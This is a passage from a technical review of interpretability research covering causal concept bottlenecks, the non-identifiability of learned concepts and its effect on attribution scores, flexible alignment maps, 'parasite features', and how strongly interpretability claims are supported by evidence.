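The language model helped most with proteins, where a newer one, GPT-5, reduced the mistakes to three. A language model used without the search algorithm made 13 mistakes on the smallest network, more than the flat bottleneck did.

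In the finished model, each concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that a further network computes from the input:

$$V_i=\sum_{j\to i}\theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j$$

Overwriting a concept changes every concept below it in the causal graph. On ordinary inputs, the model is about as accurate as models without such a graph. When the researchers remove some concepts from the Asia data, a flat bottleneck reaches 56.0% accuracy and the causal one 70.8%, close to the 71.0% of a network with no concepts. De Felice and colleagues present this as a strength, but accurate prediction from an incomplete list of concepts is also a sign of leakage, since the missing information reaches the output through the weights θ(x).

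The same channel limits what their fairness test can show. In an invented hiring scenario with celebrity portraits, attractiveness influences whether an applicant counts as "qualified", which in turn influences whether the applicant should be hired. The researchers fixed "qualified" and measured the remaining effect of the attractiveness concept on hiring. They report 0.0% for the causal model and 11.8% to 21.9% for three models without a causal graph. The zero follows from the graph, which has no other path from attractiveness to hiring. But the portrait still shows how attractive the applicant is, and the weights in the hiring equation depend on the portrait. The applicant's looks may therefore still affect the hiring decision even when changing the attractiveness concept does not.

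An experiment with coloured digits gives better evidence that a graph can improve the response to corrections. All the odd digits were green in training, so every model learned to predict parity from colour. In the test, all the even digits were green instead. The search algorithm found a connection between colour and parity, and the language model correctly deleted it. When the researchers then entered the true digit, the causal model predicted parity correctly about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model.

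### Combining the input with the graph

Chen and Zhao, in March 2026, addressed the question of how far a correction should override the evidence in the input. They assume that the graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. An exact answer would require a model of how the input itself would have looked after the intervention, which is usually unavailable. They approximate it by combining two predictions, with the overwritten concept fixed in both. One comes from a neural network that reads the input. The other comes from a probabilistic circuit, an arrangement of sums and products that computes exact probabilities from the causal graph but ignores the input. For a list of concept values a,

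$$P(a\mid x,do)\;\propto\;P_{\text{network}}(a\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;P_{\text{circuit}}(a\mid do)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a patient's record suggests a 20% chance of high cholesterol, and a user overwrites "non-smoker" with "smoker". The circuit gives smokers a 75% chance. The combined estimate is 35% if α = 0.3 and 70% if α = 0.9. With α = 0, the estimate stays at 20%, as in a flat bottleneck.

On ordinary data, this method was clearly the best on only one of four datasets, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. The large gains came when the researchers turned the images upside down, which made the neural network mostly wrong, and set α to 0.9. The method's accuracy was then 23% ahead of the next best model's on the sums after one correction, and 24% ahead on celebrity portraits after two.

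The result for digits depends on how Chen and Zhao made the data. In 80% of cases, the second digit is the first plus one (with 0 after 9), so anyone who learns the first digit can give the correct sum about 80% of the time without looking at the image. Chen and Zhao also correct concepts from the top of the graph downwards. If concepts are corrected in that order and there are no hidden common causes, the interventional probabilities are the same as ordinary conditional ones, so a model that recorded only which digits tend to occur together could have made the same update. The experiments show that dependencies between concepts make corrections more useful, but they do not test whether the arrows in the graph point the right way.

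### What a wrong graph does to the attributions

In the smoking example, the direction of one arrow determines which concept appears more important. Every row of the table below uses the same patients and network weights.

| Assumed graph | Effect of smoking | Effect of high cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking → cholesterol | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| No arrow | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cholesterol → smoking | 0.30 | 0.55 |

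If the first graph is correct, the other two wrongly rank cholesterol above smoking. The first and third graphs fit the joint data on smoking and cholesterol equally well. As long as the network reads both concepts from the patient's record, its predictions for unedited records are the same under all three graphs, so checking those predictions cannot reveal the mistake.

De Felice and colleagues observed this insensitivity in trained models. They reversed, added or removed arrows at random and retrained the model with the corrupted graph. Accuracy on the five networks fell by at most 1.6 percentage points as the share of corrupted arrows rose from 5% to 100%. They describe the model as robust to errors in the graph, which is true for prediction because the weights θ(x) can compensate. They did not measure the attributions, but these depend on the graph because overwriting a concept can only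 affect concepts that the assumed arrows lead to. Since accuracy stays stable when the graph is corrupted, a good prediction is not evidence that the graph is correct.

*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) also warns that someone could deliberately use a wrong graph to hide a bias in an algorithm. For example, the lender in an earlier section, whose model uses occupation but not sex, could leave out the arrow from sex to occupation. Overwriting the applicant's sex would then not change the score, so the report would list no effect of sex, even though the model and its decisions had not changed.

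## Whether the concepts are uniquely determined

If the graph is wrong, the estimated effects will be wrong even when the concepts are right, but the concepts may also be in doubt. In the duck example, labels showed which photographs included a bird's feet, and only the effect of the feet was unidentifiable. A researcher who has no labels and wants an algorithm to discover the concepts may know the exact effect of every variable they could propose, yet have no reason to prefer one set of variables to another.

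### Turning the axes

Suppose two independent hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, generate every image in a dataset, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If a model's output equals z₁, then an explanation in terms of these variables attributes all of the output's variance to z₁.

A second researcher describes the same images with axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

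The new variables are also independent standard normals, because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotating the axes doesn't change. A generator that starts from u₁ and u₂ can rotate the axes back and produce the same images with the same frequencies. But the output is now (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so each new variable accounts for half of the output's variance. The Shapley values of individual images change too.

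| Image (z₁, z₂) | Output | Scores of z₁ and z₂ | Scores of u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

Turning the axes by another angle θ splits the variance into shares of cos²θ and sin²θ, so every division of the credit is possible. More images would not narrow the choice, because all these descriptions fit any number of images equally well.

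The same freedom explains a well-known result about disentangled representations, in which each learned variable corresponds to one underlying factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no algorithm can learn such representations from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the models and the data.

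The problem is easy to see with normally distributed variables, but it also arises with other independent continuous variables. One can replace each value with the normal value at the same percentile, rotate the axes, and convert back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on both old ones.

An example with uniform variables shows why the assumptions must cover models as well as data. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform over the same range, their values fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the square a diamond, where an extreme value of one variable forces the other towards the middle, so the new variables are not independent. A researcher who permits only linear changes of variables can therefore reject the turned axes. This test fails if nonlinear changes are also permitted, because replacing one new variable with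 its percentile among points that share the other's value makes the two independent again.

Locatello and colleagues also compared existing training methods. The methods enforced the properties their objectives encouraged, but the researchers could not identify well-disentangled models without some supervision. A good score on the training objective is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the intended concepts.

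### Information that fixes the axes

Causal representation learning studies when an algorithm can recover the hidden causal variables behind data. Its positive results rely on extra information, usually from interventions, several environments or labels, each of which can rule out the rotated axes.

Suppose someone intervenes to raise z₁ by 3 and produces a second set of images. In the turned axes, u₁ and u₂ both rise by about 2.1, so a researcher who knows that the intervention changed only one hidden variable can reject u₁ and u₂. But if the intervention always raised z₁ and z₂ by equal amounts, only u₁ would change, and the same reasoning would select the wrong axes.

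*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for language models. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't separate the two.

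Suppose a second set of images comes from an environment where z₁ has a variance of 4 and z₂ still has a variance of 1. The original variables remain independent, but u₁ and u₂ now have a covariance of 1.5, so requiring independence in both environments excludes the turned axes. An environment where both variances rose to 4 would not help, so not every difference between environments is enough.

If annotators label some images with their values of z₁, an algorithm can learn the direction of z₁ directly. However, someone has to choose the concept in advance, and the learned concept will include the annotators' errors.

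An explanation often does not require recovering every hidden variable. In 2024, Goutham Rajendran and co-workers set the weaker aim of identifying only some chosen concepts from data in which those concepts vary. In the example, that could mean finding z₁ and leaving everything else about the image unresolved. This suits a user with a few questions about a model, although attribution still requires deciding what to hold fixed when z₁ changes.

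### Which changes alter the scores

Even with this information, most results recover the variables only up to certain changes. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) distinguish two kinds of results. Some recover the individual variables, except for their order and a separate reversible transformation of each one. Others recover only blocks of variables and leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. These ambiguities affect Shapley values differently.

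| Change that remains open | Example | Effect on Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | z₁ and z₂ exchange names | The scores move with the variables |
| Transforming one variable | 10z₁ or z₁³ replaces z₁ | None |
| Mixing within a block | Turning the axes of z₁ and z₂ | Changes the variables' scores, but not the block's score as one player |

Transforming one variable does not change its Shapley value, because setting z₁ to 2 is the same intervention as setting its cube to 8. Other measures can change. Replacing z₁ with 10z₁ reduces the variable's coefficient in the output from 1 to 0.1. Integrated gradients can change too, because the method follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, and cubing a variable bends that path. For the output z₁z₂, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of 0, each variable scores 1/2. Replacing z₁ with its cube changes the scores to 1/4 for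 the cube and 3/4 for z₂.

A user who can identify only blocks of variables should score each block as a single player, because the sum of the separate scores within a block depends on how its variables are mixed. Suppose the output is z₁²z₃, the input is (1, 0, 1) and absent variables are set to 0. The scores of z₁ and z₂ add up to 1/2. Rotating the axes of z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees gives two new variables whose scores add up to 7/12. If the block is treated as a single player, it scores 1/2 both before and after the rotation.

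### When a block keeps its causal meaning

Blocks are common in practice. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features, and some image models represent each object with a list of numbers. If two researchers learn the same block in different coordinates, it isn't obvious that setting the block to a value means the same thing in both models.

Zaghw and colleagues answer this question with constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed ones. They assume that the learned coordinates form a causal model without noise, that the blocks don't overlap, and that an exact abstraction computes each concept from its own block. Interventions must set whole blocks. Their main theorem concerns a reversible change of representation T. Every abstraction built on the blocks remains constructive if and only if

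$$T=\sigma\circ D$$

where D changes the coordinates inside each block separately and σ then reorders the coordinates.

One direction of the proof is simple, because someone who knows D and σ can undo them and compute each concept as before. For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues consider the most detailed abstraction, in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If this abstraction still holds in the new coordinates, each old block must be computable from a single group of them, which is possible only when T has the stated form.

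A change of coordinates can cause problems when it mixes variables from different blocks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are binary variables, each a block with its own concept, and the new coordinates are y₂ = x₂ and y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the current value of y₂ instead of to a constant, and the first concept depends on both coordinates. Rotating the axes of z₁ and z₂ has the same effect if they belong to different blocks, but is harmless if they share one.

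The guarantee covers all abstractions at once, so a particular abstraction may still hold after a change that mixes blocks. It also requires the researcher to track which coordinates belong to which concept after the change. No guarantee covers editing only one coordinate of a block.

A concept may also correspond to many values of its block. Setting the concept then requires a rule for choosing one of them, just as setting a bar requires choosing a row. Zaghw and colleagues choose the value closest to the current one.

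They tested such edits on artificial data generated from two pairs of numbers, each made up of a concept and a nuisance value. They trained a reference autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, and ten others, all with two blocks of two coordinates. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to keep. They set a concept by editing its block in the reference model, translated the edit into these four models, and compared the results with what the true generator would have produced. The errors were between 0.9% and 1.2% of the data's variance, against about 0.7% in the reference model.

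The experiment supports the claim that edits can move between models, but the conditions were favourable because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the generator and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. The theorem also assumes a block that already has a causal meaning. It shows that the choice of internal coordinates can't destroy that meaning, but a researcher still has to establish it first.

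### Maps that fit any algorithm

In a trained network, the activations are not hidden and researchers can intervene on them as often as they like. The choice of axes returns in the alignment map, the reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates before a swap. Distributed alignment search restricts this map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction and proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

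- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer;
- some activations in each layer lead to every possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The carry example roughly shows why this works. After 14 + 11 receives the carry from 17 + 15, the answer should be 35. Each input has its own activations, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. The swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Even if no part of the network computes a carry, the map can assign this combination to any unused activations, including some that make the later layers return 35.

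Such maps can also be learned surprisingly well. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the expected algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers. Flexible nonlinear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the map. When the network's weights were random, the most flexible map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80%.

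Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task with Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models they tested learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model's accuracy on the task began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers aligned the algorithm with the model nearly perfectly from the start of training.

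A model with random weights has not learned to follow the names, so the map must be supplying most of the algorithm. A high score from a map this flexible is therefore no evidence about what the network computes. But in the comparison task, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

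### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map to individual neurons does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" first finds 85 circuits, parts of a network that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The paper then works in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that match the algorithms' internal gates under every interchange intervention.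 Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Different algorithms for the same function can lead to different attributions. For example, one algorithm computes XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Suppose both inputs change from 0 to 1, so the output stays 0. In the first algorithm, the two internal gates receive Shapley values of 1/2 and −1/2. In the second, both gates stay at 0 and receive values of 0. A network that fits both algorithms would therefore have two conflicting sets of internal scores for the same computation.

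Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

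These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts separately from the circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity criteria, such as choosing the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

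An explanation's concepts may not need to be uniquely determined if someone only wants to predict or control a network, since several explanations may be equally good for that purpose. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This defence is weaker for attribution, which assigns scores to the quantities that an explanation names.

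### What could justify a restriction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They compare the result of Sutter and colleagues to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept that an unrestricted map gives genuine control over the network in principle, but deny that it always gives a good explanation.

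A good explanation, in their view, should also predict what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on tasks that nobody has fully specified. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table for shapes and faces would not support that prediction.

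Experiments by Sutter and colleagues partly support this reply. Their nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test names were absent from the maps' training data. Rotations also followed the Pythia model's progress more closely than the nonlinear maps did, fitting the algorithm well only after the model had been trained. However, the rotations' accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy on the task itself, which suggests that even rotations may add something the network has not learned.

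Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the choice of restriction open and think the right one may differ between systems and tasks. They suggest that a focus on linear maps may be partly justified, because later parts of a network can probably read linear information easily. But a restriction to linear maps can miss real variables, since researchers have trained small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. It can also admit false ones, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in November in *Parasite Features* (2026).

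In a hypothetical network, a number g is −1 when a sentence's subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman, and g has no effect on anything. Another number, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if it is positive. For a singular subject, n is −1. We can also describe the network with the coordinates g and n − 2g, which are a reversible linear function of g and n. For a sentence about a man, n − 2g is 1. If we replace g with its value from a sentence about a woman and hold n − 2g fixed, n becomes 3 and the verb becomes plural. The choice of coordinates alone makes gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

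No rotation can do this here, because swapping one rotated coordinate raises n by at most 1, which only brings it to the boundary. But Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also find such "parasite features" under stricter conditions. Unlike the dormant pathways described earlier, a parasite feature can use a direction that is active in ordinary runs.

They then looked for parasite features in real language models, using rotations followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In a Pythia model, they found a feature that makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, although gender has no such effect in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that passes the test for the carry, the variable that rotations had failed to isolate in the MIB benchmark.

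The carry feature looks much less convincing under further tests. Removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of the network may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. But the same carry information could also make the model add or subtract amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if the model uses the feature to add.

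The geometry provides another check. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where interventions produced singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

Testing on new inputs would not expose every parasite feature, because a direction that separates men from women may do so in new sentences too. In the gender example, the proposed algorithm fails on ordinary sentences, since the model writes "the woman is". The carry is a harder case, because an algorithm with a carry predicts every ordinary sum correctly. Restricting the maps is therefore only a starting point. The case for a variable is stronger if the same search fails on a random network, the variable works on inputs unlike those used to find it, and removing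 it damages the behaviour.

### Matching claims to evidence

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl (association, intervention and counterfactual) to state how strong an interpretability claim is and what evidence it needs. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
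|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works against new attacks |
| For one harmful request that the model answered, a specified change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | It would work for other requests |

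Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their view is too pessimistic for claims about activations, because anyone with a deterministic network can rerun the same prompt with changed activations. It is more plausible for claims about concepts, because the researcher also has to know which change to the activations amounts to a change in the concept.

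Evidence at the right level may still fit several explanations. If swapping a component changes the output, that component is sufficient to produce the change, but other components might be too. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that fit their evidence equally well.

A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. For example, authors often wrote that a component "encodes" something when they had shown only that swapping it changed the output. The study inferred a claim's strength largely from its verbs, which may reflect habits of the field, so it measures the risk of misunderstanding more than the rate of false findings.

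Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability methods by success on practical test tasks, without asking whether the methods find the right variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They note that probes trained on sparse autoencoder features became unreliable when the data changed.

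Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different tasks need different degrees of uniqueness. A linear classifier works equally well if the axes are rotated or stretched. Steering a model may require only finding the right block of variables. Editing a single piece of knowledge, they say, requires individual variables, because changing a mixed variable would also alter something else. They leave open how much uniqueness is enough in practice. For attribution, however, the rotation example shows that scores for single concepts require individual variables, while a score for a whole block requires only that nothing outside the block mixes with it.
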